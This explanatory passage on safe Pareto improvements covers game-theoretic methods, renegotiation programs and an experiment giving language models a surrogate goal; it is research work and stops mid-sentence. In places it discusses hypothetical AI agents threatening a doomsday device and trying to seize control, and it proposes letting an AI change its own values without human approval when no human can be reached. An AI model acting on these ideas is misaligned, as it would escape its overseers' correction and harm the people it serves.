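The game Hawk–Dove–Crazy illustrates this. Hawk beats Dove, Dove beats Crazy and Crazy beats Hawk. One outcome, worth 6 to player 1 and 2 to player 2, is Pareto optimal and so can't change. Player 2 has other payoffs both above and below 2, so any linear rule that kept 2 fixed and raised the payoffs on one side of it would lower those on the other. Player 2's payoffs must therefore all stay the same. Player 1's highest payoff is 6, so the token game can move each of player 1's payoffs halfway towards 6, using the rule 0.5*v* + 3.

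The difficult outcome is the one worth 4 to player 1 and 0 to player 2. Player 1 now has to get 5 while player 2 still gets exactly 0, and no lottery over the original outcomes produces those payoffs. But the original game includes an outcome worth 5 to each player, which they don't reach by default because it involves dominated actions. They can promise to choose this outcome and have player 2 burn 5, leaving player 2 with 0.

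With two players, an SPI with money burning exists in either of these cases:

- No outcome of the reduced game is Pareto optimal.
- The reduced game has exactly one Pareto optimal pair of payoffs, which includes the highest payoff that some player gets in the reduced game, and that player also has a lower payoff there.

This also excludes the 60-or-40 game. In two-player games where ordinary token games can't help, burning money can benefit only one player. In Hawk–Dove–Crazy, player 2 loses nothing by agreeing, but has to promise to destroy 5 in some cases purely for player 1's benefit.

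### Payments between the players

Payments are more useful than burning because the other player receives what one player gives up. Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that the players can transfer payoff without losses or limits. A token game can then use any payoffs whose total lies between the lowest and highest totals in the original game.

In their Asymmetric Chicken, neither action dominates the other, so the whole game survives. Without payments, the only possible token game SPIs in such games are agreements on a single result. Each cell shows the original payoffs and then those in a token game with payments:

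| | Dare | Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| **Dare** | −9, −9 → −6, −9 | 6, 1 → 6, 1 |
| **Swerve** | 1, 5 → 2, 5 | 3, 3 → 3.6, 3 |

Each of player 1's payoffs changes from *v* to 0.8*v* + 1.2, and player 2's stay the same. Suppose the token outcome is that player 1 swerves and player 2 dares. The players actually do the reverse, which gives them 6 and 1. Player 1 then pays 4 to player 2, so they end up with 2 and 5 instead of 1 and 5.

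No other token game of this type gives either player more at any outcome. The outcome worth 6 and 1 has the highest total, 7, so it can't change. Player 2's payoff of 1 there lies between its other payoffs, so all of player 2's payoffs have to stay the same. When player 2 gets 5, player 1's payoff can rise from 1 to at most 2, because the total can't exceed 7. The straight line that keeps 6 at 6 and takes 1 to 2 is 0.8*v* + 1.2, where *v* is player 1's original payoff.

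Payments can also benefit both players. If the payoff of 6 is lowered to 5, the game becomes symmetric, and payments alone no longer help. Suppose, however, that player 2 can also concede, which gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 nothing. Player 2 would never do this by default, but the players can promise to use the concession and share the 8. Both players' payoffs then follow the rule 0.5*v* + 2.5, so payoffs of 5 and 1 become 5 and 3, and a crash gives each player −2 instead of −9.

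For any number of players, an SPI with payments exists if no outcome of the reduced game reaches the highest total in the original game. If some outcomes do, there has to be a player who meets all of these conditions:

- The player gets the same payoff in every outcome of the reduced game that reaches the highest total.
- This is the player's highest or lowest payoff in the reduced game.
- The player has at least one other payoff in the reduced game.

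A linear program can find the improvement. This is a standard type of optimisation problem in which the objective and all the constraints are linear, and computers can solve it efficiently. Let *W* be the highest total in the original game, and let *v*ᵢ be player *i*'s payoff in an outcome of the reduced game. The program chooses two numbers for each player, *m*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ, to maximise the sum of

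*m*ᵢ*v*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ − *v*ᵢ

over all players and all the different payoff combinations in the reduced game, subject to three constraints:

- *m*ᵢ ≥ 0 for every player.
- *m*ᵢ*v*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ ≥ *v*ᵢ for every player and outcome, so that nobody loses.
- The sum of *m*ᵢ*v*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ over the players is at most *W* for every outcome, so that the players can afford it.

An SPI exists exactly when the maximum is above zero. In Asymmetric Chicken, the maximum is 3 + 1 + 0.6 = 4.6, all of which goes to player 1. If a solution sets some *m*ᵢ to zero, player *i* no longer cares which outcome occurs, and the games are no longer isomorphic. Mixing in a small share of the original payoffs fixes this. The players can also choose a different objective, such as maximizing the smaller of their two expected gains.

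It matters that the players agree on the payments jointly. In *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*, Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) discuss games in which each player separately promises payments that depend on the outcome. Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie had shown that such promises can lead to inefficient equilibria even when the original game has a Pareto optimal one. Geffner and colleagues attribute this to a prisoner's dilemma much like that of the two owners who rewarded their managers for sales.

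### Selling the losses to an outsider

In the symmetric version of Chicken, the players' payoffs total 6 in every outcome except a crash, and payments between the players can't produce an SPI. The players could easily avoid the crash, but keeping the value they saved would make daring more attractive. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest that the players sell that value in advance.

The players create a security that pays its holder 24 if both write "dare" in the token game and nothing otherwise. The 24 is the difference between their usual total payoff of 6 and their total of −18 in a crash. They sell the security to an outside bettor, split the price equally and then play the token game. If both write "dare", they both swerve in the real game, which gives them 3 each, and each pays the bettor 12. Each ends up with −9, the same as in a crash, plus half the price of the security.

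In the mixed equilibrium, each player dares with probability 1/6, so the security is worth 24 × 1/36 = 2/3. If the bettor pays that much, the players' expected total rises from 16/3 to 6, the highest total in the game. More generally, if the bettor pays the security's full expected value under some set of beliefs, the players' expected total under those beliefs equals the game's highest total.

The same method works for the 60-or-40 game. The principals sell a security that pays 100 if both sides ask for 60. If this happens, they actually divide the 100 and give it all to the bettor. It happens 4% of the time in the mixed equilibrium, so the security is worth 4 and each principal's expected payoff rises from 48 to 50.

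Any positive price gives the players an SPI, because they receive the same amount whatever happens next. The bettor only has to think the security might pay out. This method fails only if every outcome of the reduced game has the same total and no outcome outside it has a higher total.

The bettor needs beliefs about how the players will play, though the players themselves do not, and the bettor can lose money. Sauerberg and Oesterheld compare this to insurance in reverse, since the players receive a fixed sum at the start and pay out if things go badly. If nobody wants to take the bet, two pairs of players in separate disputes can swap securities, so that each pair receives whatever the other saves.

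Selling the security must not change how the players behave. They must be unable to make other commitments beforehand, because they could otherwise raise the price by making a crash more likely. The bettor must also be unable to interfere, because someone who would collect 24 from a crash has a good reason to provoke one. The price might reveal how likely an outsider thinks a crash is, so Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest hiding it in escrow until the game is over. The players also need enough money to pay, which isn't a problem when the disputed 100 covers the whole payout.

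### Tests on random games

To measure how often these methods work, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, drawing every payoff independently from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. For each method, they looked for the SPI that increased the players' combined payoff the most, treating all outcomes of the reduced game as equally likely. They also recorded whether both players could gain and, if so, whether both had the same favourite SPI.

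They did not include outside bettors, whose value they had already shown in theory. The simplest method in the table is an agreement on a single outcome, which must be at least as good for both players as every outcome of the reduced game. With "copied actions", principals can assign different payoffs to copies of the same action.

| Method | Games with an SPI | Average gain per game | Only one player can gain | Both gain, same favourite | Both gain, different favourites |
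|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agreed result | 7.5% | 0.044 | 0% | 4.9% | 2.7% |
| – with payments | 10.1% | 0.050 | 0% | 4.7% | 5.4% |
| Assigned payoffs | 6.4% | 0.042 | 0% | 6.2% | 0.2% |
| – with copied actions | 7.4% | 0.048 | 0% | 6.8% | 0.7% |
| – with payments | 12.1% | 0.053 | 0% | 4.7% | 7.4% |
| Token game | 9.0% | 0.046 | 1.0% | 4.9% | 3.2% |
| – with money burning | 10.6% | 0.049 | 2.6% | 4.9% | 3.2% |
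| – with payments | 46.3% | 0.151 | 33.0% | 4.9% | 8.3% |

Token games with payments stand out for how often they help, but in 71% of the games where they do, only one player can gain. Both players can gain in about 13% of all games, only slightly more than the 12% for assigned payoffs with payments. A player who can't gain may still agree to the arrangement, but has little reason to spend time or money setting it up.

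The results also depend on which actions the players rule out. In the figures above, players rule out an action only if another single action strictly dominates it. Sauerberg and Oesterheld also tried mixed dominance, which rules out an action if some random mixture of other actions is always better. For example, suppose one action always yields 4, while two others yield 10 and 0 against one opposing move and 0 and 10 against the other. A coin toss between those two yields 5 on average against either move, so the first action is ruled out.

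This stronger assumption made SPIs between 11.3% and 53.4% more common in relative terms, depending on the method. (The appendix gives the top figure as 54.1%.) The largest relative increase was for money burning, from 10.6% of games to 16.4%, and the smallest was for token games with payments, from 46.3% to 51.6%. The two increases are similar in percentage points.

When there are several SPIs to choose from, the players can disagree about which to use. This is known as the SPI selection problem. When both players can gain from assigned payoffs, they prefer the same SPI in about 97% of games. This falls to 61% for ordinary token games. It falls further, to 37%, for token games with payments, because payments let players shift gains from one to the other.

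Sauerberg and Oesterheld also measured how much the players' interests conflicted when they preferred different SPIs. If one player gets their favourite SPI, the other gets on average 46% of their maximum gain with assigned payoffs, 15% with a token game and 9% with a token game and payments. At the compromise chosen by the Nash bargaining solution, each player gets 82%, 68% and 62% of their maximum respectively. These figures assume that both players know how much every SPI is worth to each of them.

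### From random games to real bargaining

Random payoffs make the methods easier to compare, but the percentages are weak evidence of how often the methods would work in practice. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found a similar pattern when they drew payoffs from a normal distribution, but those payoffs were still independent of one another. In real bargaining, payoffs are usually related. For example, when two sides divide a fixed sum, every agreement has the same total.

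Exact ties like these have essentially no chance of occurring in the random games, but they can determine whether payments work. Payments can't produce an SPI in the 60-or-40 game, where all three agreements have a total of 100. If the first side valued its 60 at 61, an SPI with payments would exist, but in a breakdown that side would get only about 2.9 instead of 0, and the other side would get nothing. A count of how many games have an SPI would include this game despite the small gain.

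Some methods may also be more useful in practice than in random games. Large random games seldom have strictly dominated actions, whereas people in a dispute often have options that both sides would reject by default but could use together, like the full claims in the Seaway Dispute. A breakdown in a real negotiation can also be far worse than any agreement, so even an SPI that rarely makes a difference could be valuable.

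The experiments also assume that the players' payoffs are known. Suppose country 1 in the Seaway Dispute values war at −20, but the countries design the token game as if it were −10. To keep country 1's incentives the same, two "navy" tokens would have to be worth −10 to it. The agreed coin toss between a war and two announcements is worth −9, so writing "navy" is slightly less risky for country 1 than it should be. Neither side would see a broken promise, because both would have done what they agreed.

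## Whether each side would agree to a safe Pareto improvement

If every side adopts a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) and nobody otherwise changes how they bargain, all end up at least as well off. But each side decides separately whether to join, and may worry that the others will bargain differently once it does. DiGiovanni's 2026 research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk describes three ways this could go wrong.

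A principal that agrees to a safe Pareto improvement may then demand more, because failed talks would harm it less. Suppose two principals are dividing 100 units and agree on a less harmful outcome if talks fail. One that would have asked for 40 may now risk asking for 60. The other can protect itself by joining only on condition that its partner doesn't bargain harder as a result.

That condition does not protect against a side that refuses to join. A firm that stays out may conclude that a rival who joined is keen to avoid conflict, and ask it for 60.

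The sides may also insist on different SPIs, which is called the SPI selection problem. Macé and colleagues give the example of two countries that would fight over a territory but could hold a lottery for it instead. Suppose the territory is worth 100 to each country, country A has a 70% chance of winning a war, and war would cost each country 30. War is worth 40 to A and nothing to B. A lottery with the same odds as the war is worth 70 to A and 30 to B, and an even lottery is worth 50 to each. Both countries prefer either lottery to war, but if A accepts only the first and B only the second, they fight.

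### Choosing a program on uncertain beliefs

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé look for conditions that avoid all three problems in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*. The players submit programs that can read each other, as in program equilibrium, but they need not reach a Nash equilibrium. Each player assigns probabilities to the programs the other might submit and picks the program with the highest expected payoff given those beliefs. These choices form a subjective equilibrium, in which the players' beliefs can be wrong.

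In their Scheduling Game, two AI assistants arrange a meeting for their principals, who meet only if the assistants choose the same one of three slots:

| What the assistants choose | First principal's payoff | Second principal's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Both choose slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Both choose slot 3 | 1 | 1 |
| They choose different slots | 0 | 0 |

The first player might expect the second to submit a program that chooses slot 1 if the other program is "always slot 1", and slot 2 otherwise. Submitting "always slot 1" then gives the first player 3 if the guess is right and 0 if the second player's program is "always slot 2". Submitting "always slot 2" gives 1 in both cases, so "always slot 1" is better if the guess has more than a one in three chance of being right. If the second player reasons the same way and submits "always slot 2", the players choose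 different slots and don't meet, even though each program could read the other.

### A renegotiation program, line by line

A renegotiation program contains a default program, which is whatever the player would otherwise have submitted, and a renegotiation function. The function takes any outcome and returns one that is at least as good for both players. The program then works as follows:

1. It checks whether the other program is also a renegotiation program. If not, it runs its default program against the other program and stops.
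2. If so, it works out what the two default programs would do against each other.
3. It applies both players' renegotiation functions to that outcome and compares the results.
4. If the results match, it plays its part of the improved outcome.
5. If they differ, it plays what its default program would have played against the other default program.

Suppose both players in the Scheduling Game put their stubborn programs inside renegotiation programs, with functions that turn any mismatch into slot 3. In step 2, the renegotiation programs determine that the defaults would choose slots 1 and 2. Both functions return slot 3, so the principals meet and get 1 each instead of nothing.

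A player would add the renegotiation routine because doing so never lowers its payoff, whichever program the other player submits. If the other program can't renegotiate, or proposes a different improvement, both sides act as they would have done anyway. If the proposals match, the result is at least as good for both.

This argument assumes that the other program won't punish the routine. If the two programs don't reach a new outcome, the other program must respond as it would have to the default program alone. A program would break this assumption if it gave in to "always slot 1" but held out for slot 2 when it found a renegotiation routine around the same instruction. DiGiovanni and colleagues consider such behaviour implausible because the routine hasn't changed how its owner treats the punisher. They also assume that a player who expects the same payoff with or without the routine will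 include it.

### Proposing several outcomes at once

The players still have to propose the same improvement. If the first player's function turns a mismatch into slot 1 and the second player's turns it into slot 2, there is no match in step 3 and the meeting fails.

Players can reduce this risk by each naming a set of acceptable outcomes. If the sets overlap, a fixed rule picks an outcome from the overlap such that no other outcome there is better for both players. Otherwise, the default outcome stands. A player can name its favourite outcome along with others that are worse than the favourite for both sides, so that it can still gain something if the other side won't accept the favourite.

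But naming an extra outcome can also lower a side's own payoff. Suppose that in the game where each side asks for 60 or 40, the players can use lotteries, which makes average payoffs such as 40 each possible. Both sides have asked for 60, and the first side is considering adding (40, 40) to its set. If the second side would accept nothing else in that set, the addition raises the first side's payoff from 0 to 40. But if the second side would also accept (50, 35), which the first side had already named, the rule might now pick (40, 40) instead, and the first side would get 40 instead of 50. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program's set depend on how the other program chooses its own.

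The players also need to use the same rule for picking from the overlap. This is much easier than the original problem, because a player who dislikes a rule can compensate by naming a smaller set. For example, if both players name the same single outcome, every rule picks it. The players therefore have little reason to fight over the rule, and agreeing on one is more like choosing a shared convention.

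### The Pareto meet minimum

With these programs, each player can secure a minimum payoff that DiGiovanni and colleagues call the Pareto meet minimum, following the economist Matthew Rabin. To find it, list the Pareto-efficient (that is, Pareto optimal) outcomes. Each player's minimum is the lowest payoff that player gets in any of them:

*u*ᵢ(minimum) = min *u*ᵢ(*a*) over all efficient outcomes *a*.

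In the 60-or-40 game, the efficient outcomes give each side 60, 50 or 40, so each side's minimum is 40. If both ask for 60, renegotiation guarantees them 40 each instead of nothing, though it may leave 20 of the 100 unused.

In the full version of their explanation, Macé and colleagues apply the same idea to a game called Costly War. Two countries can divide a territory worth 100 however they like, or fight a war that reduces each country's payoff by 50.

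| Game | Payoffs after a clash | Worst efficient outcome for each player | Guaranteed minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling Game | 0, 0 | The other player's favourite slot | 1, 1 |
| 60 or 40 | 0, 0 | The other side gets 60 | 40, 40 |
| Costly War | −50, −50 | The other side gets everything | 0, 0 |

The guarantee in Costly War is no better than surrendering the whole territory, but it saves both countries the cost of the war. Macé and colleagues argue that two powers could use the guarantee to rule out mutual annihilation if both would rather yield to any demand than be annihilated.

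To secure the minimum, each player adds outcomes to the set it would otherwise have used. If that original set leads to outcome *a*, the player adds every outcome that meets two conditions. The other player must get exactly the larger of its guaranteed minimum and its payoff from *a*, and the player itself must get at least the larger of its own guaranteed minimum and its own payoff from *a*. DiGiovanni and colleagues call this set of additions the player's Pareto meet projection.

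After a clash in the 60-or-40 game, the first side adds outcomes that give the second exactly 40 and itself at least 40, from (40, 40) up to (60, 40). The second side adds outcomes from (40, 40) up to (40, 60). The two sets overlap only at (40, 40). If a clash instead led to a lawsuit that left the sides with 45 and 10, the sets would overlap at (45, 40), because the lawsuit already gives the first side more than its minimum of 40.

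The proof that both players will add these outcomes to their sets resembles the argument for the simpler programs. If the other player's set contains none of the added outcomes, they make no difference. If it contains some, those are at least as good for both players as the previous result, so a reasonable rule for picking outcomes won't leave either worse off. Adding them therefore never hurts a player, as long as the other player doesn't respond by removing outcomes from its own set. If both players add them, their sets must share an outcome that gives each player at least its minimum.

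Each player offers the other only what the other would get by conceding completely, because a larger offer would give the other a reason to hold out. If the first player also offered (45, 55) after a clash, the second might refuse the (60, 40) it would otherwise have accepted.

According to DiGiovanni and colleagues, Rabin showed that communication before a game guarantees these payoffs if the players know each other's strategies, but not if they only have beliefs about them. The new result allows for mistaken beliefs but requires programs that both sides can read.

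### Why renegotiation guarantees no more

Players who can reach (40, 40) might stop there, even though they could split the 100 evenly. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that this can happen even if the players renegotiate many times and gain something in every round.

Suppose there are ten rounds, and each side believes it will very probably end up with 59.9, with the other accepting 40.1. Each is therefore willing to give the other 40.01 in the first round and 0.01 more in each later round, reaching 40.1 in the last. Giving less would probably lead to a worse deal, and giving more would gain nothing. Because neither side will give more than 40.1, each ends up with at most 40.1.

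The same construction works for any number of rounds in bargaining games where the players can't both have their favourite outcome, and the final payoffs can be as close to the minimum as one likes. The players may do better with other beliefs, but renegotiation alone can't guarantee that they will.

### A flaw in the case against punishment

The guarantee assumes that neither side would punish the other for adding outcomes. But as Lukas Finnveden pointed out and *Update for readers* acknowledges, a program that always offers the minimum makes it safer for the other side to hold out.

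Suppose the second side can have 50 for certain or hold out for 60, which it thinks the first side will give it with probability *q*. If holding out fails, it gets nothing, so it needs 60*q* > 50, or a chance of success above 83%. If the first side's program offers a fallback of 40, the condition becomes

60*q* + 40(1 − *q*) > 50,

and a chance above 50% is enough. The second side may therefore remove the even split from its set because of the fallback, which is the very response that the proof rules out.

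The proposed repair is to offer the fallback only to programs that don't respond to it by using a more restrictive set. A side would then lose the fallback if it held out because it expected to receive it. The update describes this repair as promising but not certain to work, and DiGiovanni's agenda says the algorithm still needs reworking.

### Safer conflict and higher demands

Even if a program never punishes anyone, its default can be more aggressive than the one its owner would have chosen without a safe Pareto improvement (SPI). This is a form of moral hazard, in which protection against a loss encourages people to take more risks.

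In the 60-or-40 game, this can leave both sides worse off. If both sides expect a clash to leave them with 40 each, asking for 60 is never worse than asking for 40, and it gets 10 more if the other side asks for 40. Both may then ask for 60 every time, so they always clash and end up with 40 each. Without renegotiation, they would clash only 4% of the time in the mixed equilibrium and expect 48 each, even though each clash would do more harm.

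This is consistent with the proof, which takes each player's beliefs about the other's program as given, but it shows that players may be worse off when everybody expects renegotiation than when nobody has thought of it.

Vojtěch Kovařík, whose work DiGiovanni cites, made this objection more formally. He argued that SPIs work fully as intended only if principals and delegates otherwise act as though SPIs didn't exist. Alice's threats against Bob's business illustrate the difficulty. She demands an asset worth 50, and carrying out her threat would cost her 10 and cost Bob 200. Let *g* be the probability that Bob's delegate gives in, whether she threatens the business or only threatens to burn money. Bob's expected payoff is then

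−50*g* − 200(1 − *g*) if she threatens the business, and −50*g* if she threatens to burn money.

In the first case, Bob wants a delegate that always gives in, while in the second he wants one that never does. If he chooses the delegate after learning that Alice will use the harmless threat, he can pick one that refuses every threat and still treats both kinds alike. Alice would then get −10 instead of the 32 she expected from a delegate that gives in 70% of the time. If she foresees this, she has good reason to keep threatening the business and to make sure Bob knows it.

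Bob could become more aggressive without intending to. If firms keep using whichever delegates have brought the best results, less damaging conflict will favour tougher delegates over time. Alice would find it hard to tell whether Bob's delegate is tougher than it would have been without surrogate goals.

The problem is easier to contain in an isolated dispute. Two firms could bind themselves to pay their usual lawyers according to the assigned payoffs. Even if the lawyers knew that a breakdown would no longer harm their clients, they would still lose money from it, so they would have reason to ignore a client who asked them to be tougher. A firm could get around this by hiring a more aggressive lawyer instead, if it could identify one.

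### Two tests for unchanged demands

A side that fears moral hazard might agree to a safe Pareto improvement only if the other side's demands pass some test. DiGiovanni proposes two such tests and describes both definitions as provisional.

Participation independence means that an agent makes the same demands it would have made if the other side hadn't joined the SPI. Foreknowledge independence means that it makes the same demands it would have made if it had known, before setting them, that the other side wouldn't join.

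An agent can pass the first test and fail the second. Suppose it expects its counterpart to join and therefore settles on demanding 60% of some resource:

| Situation | What the agent demands |
|---|---|
| The other side joins | 60% |
| The other side unexpectedly stays out | 60% |
| The agent knew beforehand that the other side would stay out | 50% |

The agent satisfies participation independence because its demand doesn't depend on whether the other side joins. But it asks for 60% only because it expected an SPI to soften any conflict, so it violates foreknowledge independence.

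Participation independence is easy to justify because a counterpart that joins faces the same demand as if it had refused, so joining can't weaken its position. In DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé's model, the condition always holds because the players choose their programs independently and renegotiation leaves the demands in the default programs unchanged. But both sides can still ask for 60 in every game because they expect to renegotiate, so participation independence doesn't prevent the kind of moral hazard in the 60-or-40 example.

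DiGiovanni is less sure of the exact argument for foreknowledge independence, although some researchers consider it important. One advantage is that it prevents an SPI from making outcomes worse against parties that don't use it. If the agent in the table, which demands 60%, meets a side that doesn't use the SPI and demands 50%, the demands add up to 110% and a real conflict follows. If the agent had demanded 50%, they would have agreed.

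### Better than the default, but not necessarily the best choice

An SPI in Oesterheld and Conitzer's sense is better than having the delegates play the original game with true payoffs. Oesterheld later noted that this comparison doesn't show that the SPI is better than the other instructions a principal could give, which DiGiovanni calls the justification gap.

In the Demand Game, for example, suppose Aliceland believes it could make its delegate's armed demand irrevocable and that Bobbesia would then give way. Aliceland would expect a payoff of 2 and have little reason to prefer the SPI in which both countries disarm, even though that SPI is certain to be at least as good as the default.

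One reply is to look for a change that improves on any instructions, including aggressive ones. Renegotiation programs are meant to do this. Aliceland could put its irrevocable demand in the default program and add a routine for avoiding war if Bobbesia turned out to have made the same demand. Aliceland could then be aggressive and still take part in an SPI.

Adding a renegotiation routine closes the gap that Oesterheld identified only if each side wants to add it, so the argument again depends on the assumptions about punishment. Renegotiation also doesn't discourage aggressive defaults. In DiGiovanni's example, two AI agents negotiate over the values of a successor. One demands a 50% share, while the other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if it doesn't get it. With renegotiation, they make the same demands, but when these conflict, each tries to seize control without using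 the device. Both are better off than if the device had been used, though they still fail to agree.

### Why the order of commitments may matter

As part of an answer to the justification gap, Oesterheld suggests adopting a surrogate goal before deciding on any other commitments. Suppose Bob first gives his delegate the goal of preventing Alice from burning money, then leaves it every later decision. When the delegate decides how firmly to resist her, it regards burned money as a real loss, so it has no reason to resist more firmly than it would have resisted threats to the business.

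If Bob sets the delegate's bargaining policy before adding the surrogate goal, he can anticipate that any threats will move to a target he doesn't care about. He may therefore tell the delegate to refuse all of Alice's demands. Once he adds the surrogate goal, the delegate would mind the burned money, but its policy would already be fixed.

Full delegation at the right moment may be hard to arrange. Oesterheld mentions someone who plans to hand their resources to an AI with a surrogate goal in 20 years. Until then, they might make many decisions differently because they expect to be protected, including how to train the AI. Adopting the surrogate goal before making the final bargaining commitments wouldn't undo those earlier choices.

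How much the order matters depends partly on which test a counterpart applies. If foreknowledge independence is necessary, a policy that Bob set because he expected a surrogate goal could by itself deter Alice. If participation independence is sufficient, the order may matter less. DiGiovanni treats this as an open question.

### Assumptions that remain unresolved

The model assumes that both players commit at the same time, without treating their own choice as evidence of what the other will choose. Real agents may commit one after the other. The first agent to announce a commitment might influence the other's choice, and its decision to include a renegotiation routine might reveal something about its private information. DiGiovanni reports that, in unpublished work, the central argument doesn't seem to need simultaneous commitment, but that this needs more careful checking. More speculatively,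 advanced AI systems might respond both to another agent's commitment and to the beliefs and decision theory behind it.

The assumptions about punishment also require agents to respond to the details of each other's programs. An agent may ignore those details for fear that others would exploit its responses. It might instead follow a crude rule, such as demanding more from anyone who uses SPIs. A counterpart could then lose by using SPIs, however carefully it had written its own program.

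To verify participation independence, an agent's counterpart has to know that its own participation hasn't led the agent to demand more. That requires finding out what the agent would have demanded if the counterpart had stayed out. This is possible in the model because each player can see how the other's program responds to any input. It would be much harder with an AI delegate whose behaviour nobody can read from its code. DiGiovanni suggests that giving the delegate a surrogate goal and full control might avoid the problem, since the counterpart would need to verify only the change of goal. Even that would be hard to verify in a system whose actual objective may differ from the one it was trained to have.

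The model also assumes that each player knows what every outcome is worth to the other. Macé and colleagues expect that agents could handle private payoffs with commitments that reveal information only under certain conditions, but the proof doesn't cover this.

### How early decisions could rule out SPIs

DiGiovanni thinks advanced AI systems would probably use SPIs without special encouragement, but he isn't certain enough to leave this to chance. Early systems or the people in charge of them might make SPIs impossible, or remove other parties' reasons to take part.

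Bad timing could remove the incentive to take part. If surrogate goals work only when they come before other commitments, nobody may trust a surrogate goal that an AI adopts after rushing to lock in its demands. If SPIs are less attractive when one side moves first, waiting too long could also remove the incentive. Without knowing which assumptions matter, developers can't easily tell which of these mistakes they are making.

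Other decisions could prevent an SPI even when everyone wants one. Developers who worry about misaligned AI might forbid a system to change its values without human approval. DiGiovanni imagines a war between AI systems that has killed everyone who could approve such a change. The surviving system could then never adopt a surrogate goal, even if doing so would help it greatly in later conflicts. He suggests a narrow exception for surrogate goals when no human can be consulted, and thinks this exception would carry little risk of misalignment.

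The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to collect scenarios like this and, if possible, turn them into a short checklist for developers and AI systems. A checklist would help less if the main danger came from a general race to commit first.

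## Giving a language model a surrogate goal

A surrogate goal redirects threats only if the delegate responds to a surrogate threat as it would have responded to the default threat. Oesterheld and colleagues tried to get language models to respond this way, in what they believe is the first experiment on surrogate goals. Their surrogate goal was to prevent threateners from burning their own money. When nobody makes a surrogate threat, the model should behave as it did before.

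### Three threats in each scenario

The experiment used 101 scenarios. In one of them, David, who owns a restaurant, has refused to pay a fraudulent company for a listing in its online directory. The company's default threat is to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant. Its surrogate threat is to burn the money that spreading the rumours would have cost. Each scenario also has a pointless threat to spend the same amount on something that neither side cares about, such as baking pineapple pizzas. A model that also gave in to pointless threats would be ignoring what the threatener planned to do.

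GPT-4 wrote the scenarios, and people reviewed each one twice and corrected most of them. In one of the examples that GPT-4 had to imitate, an airline wants an airport to cut its landing fees by $30,000 and threatens to cancel a route. Canceling it would cost the airline $100,000 and the airport $6.5 million, so the airport has good reason to give in. The surrogate threat is to burn $100,000, and the pointless threat is to cut up $100,000 worth of pineapples.

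Early trials exposed two problems with the models' default behaviour. First, some models never gave in to any threat, which makes a surrogate goal trivial to implement because they already treat default and surrogate threats alike. Second, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as much as to default ones. Oesterheld and colleagues suspect this is because people in the training text rarely make threats without some reason to think they will work.

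They therefore wrote a longer prompt that instructed the model to act only for its user, to give in to highly effective threats and to ignore any threat that wouldn't harm the user. So this prompt partly determined the default behaviour that the surrogate goal had to reproduce.

The researchers sampled 20 responses to each threat to estimate how often the model gave in. They tested models with and without a chain of thought, which is reasoning that a model writes out before it answers.

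### Four ways to implement the goal

The simplest method was another prompt, which explained surrogate goals and instructed the model to treat a threat to burn $1,000 exactly like a threat to spend $1,000 on harming the user. It also included short examples of texts that do and don't contain a surrogate threat.

The prompt didn't include examples of complete responses, although these often help language models. The right response depends on how the particular model already behaves. For example, if a model gives in to a default threat 25% of the time, its prompt might need four responses to the matching surrogate threat, one that gives in and three that refuse.

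The three-step method splits the task into separate calls to the model:

1. Detection: the model decides whether somebody is making a coercive threat to burn their own banknotes.
2. Translation: if so, the model rewrites the scenario with an ordinary threat that would cost the threatener the same amount, and leaves everything else alone.
3. Response: the model decides whether to give in to the rewritten threat. If the detection step found no surrogate threat, it gets the original text instead.

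In one example for the translation step, a bestselling author threatens to burn $500,000 unless a publisher adds $300,000 to the promotion budget for their books. In the translated version, the author threatens to leave the publisher, which would also cost the author $500,000.

Each call has its own context, the text that the model can see when it responds. When the model decides whether to give in, its context contains only the translated scenario, with no mention of burned money or surrogate goals. If detection and translation work perfectly, the model must give in as often as it would to the default threat, because it is answering the same question.

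A model that went through all three steps in one context would know that nobody was really threatening its user, and might refuse more often for that reason. An explanation of surrogate goals might also lead it to reason more like a game theorist. But Oesterheld and colleagues didn't test a single-context version, so their results don't show how much of the method's success comes from separating the contexts.

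A variant of the three-step method used a translator made by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 (training it further) on pairs of surrogate and default threats from 71 scenarios. The other 30 scenarios were kept for testing.

The remaining method was to fine-tune a model to respond correctly without intermediate steps. Ideally, a developer would measure how likely the model is to give in to each default threat and train it to be equally likely to give in to the matching surrogate threat. OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepted only input-output examples, so the researchers paired each surrogate threat with sampled responses to the matching default threat. GPT-3.5 might therefore learn to respond to a threat to burn money by reasoning about the damage that rumours could do to a restaurant. The method worked surprisingly well, even though this mismatch could have confused the model.

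The researchers compared three sources of training responses:

- GPT-3.5's own responses to default threats.
- GPT-4's responses to default threats.
- GPT-4's responses to surrogate threats, after a prompt that explained the surrogate goal.

GPT-4 gives in at a different rate from GPT-3.5, so some of GPT-4's responses were discarded to match GPT-3.5's rate. For example, if GPT-3.5 gives in 20% of the time and GPT-4 produces 12 responses that give in and 8 that refuse, keeping all 8 refusals and only 2 of the 12 that give in produces a 20% rate.

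The training data also included default threats, to keep the model's responses to them unchanged, and pointless threats, which the model had to refuse. Each version trained on 69 scenarios, with the other 32 kept for testing. Training on answers without reasoning worked poorly.

### Measuring the difference

Let *p* be the probability that the unmodified model gives in to the default threat in some scenario, and let *q* be the probability that the model with the surrogate goal gives in to the surrogate threat. The main measure is the mean squared error, which is the average of

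(*q* − *p*)²

over the scenarios. A score of 0 would be a perfect match, and 0.001 corresponds to a difference of roughly 3 percentage points. Squaring prevents errors in opposite directions from cancelling out. A model that gives in 20 points too often in half the scenarios and 20 points too rarely in the rest has an average difference of zero, but a mean squared error of 0.04.

The researchers can't observe *p* and *q* directly, because they have only 20 responses to each threat. Suppose both probabilities are really 50%. The two samples will still usually differ by chance, and the squared difference between them will average 0.025, as though the model's behaviour had changed by about 16 points. To correct for this, they subtract an estimate of the variation that chance produces. If the model gives in at rates *x* and *y* in two samples of *n* responses, the estimate for that scenario is

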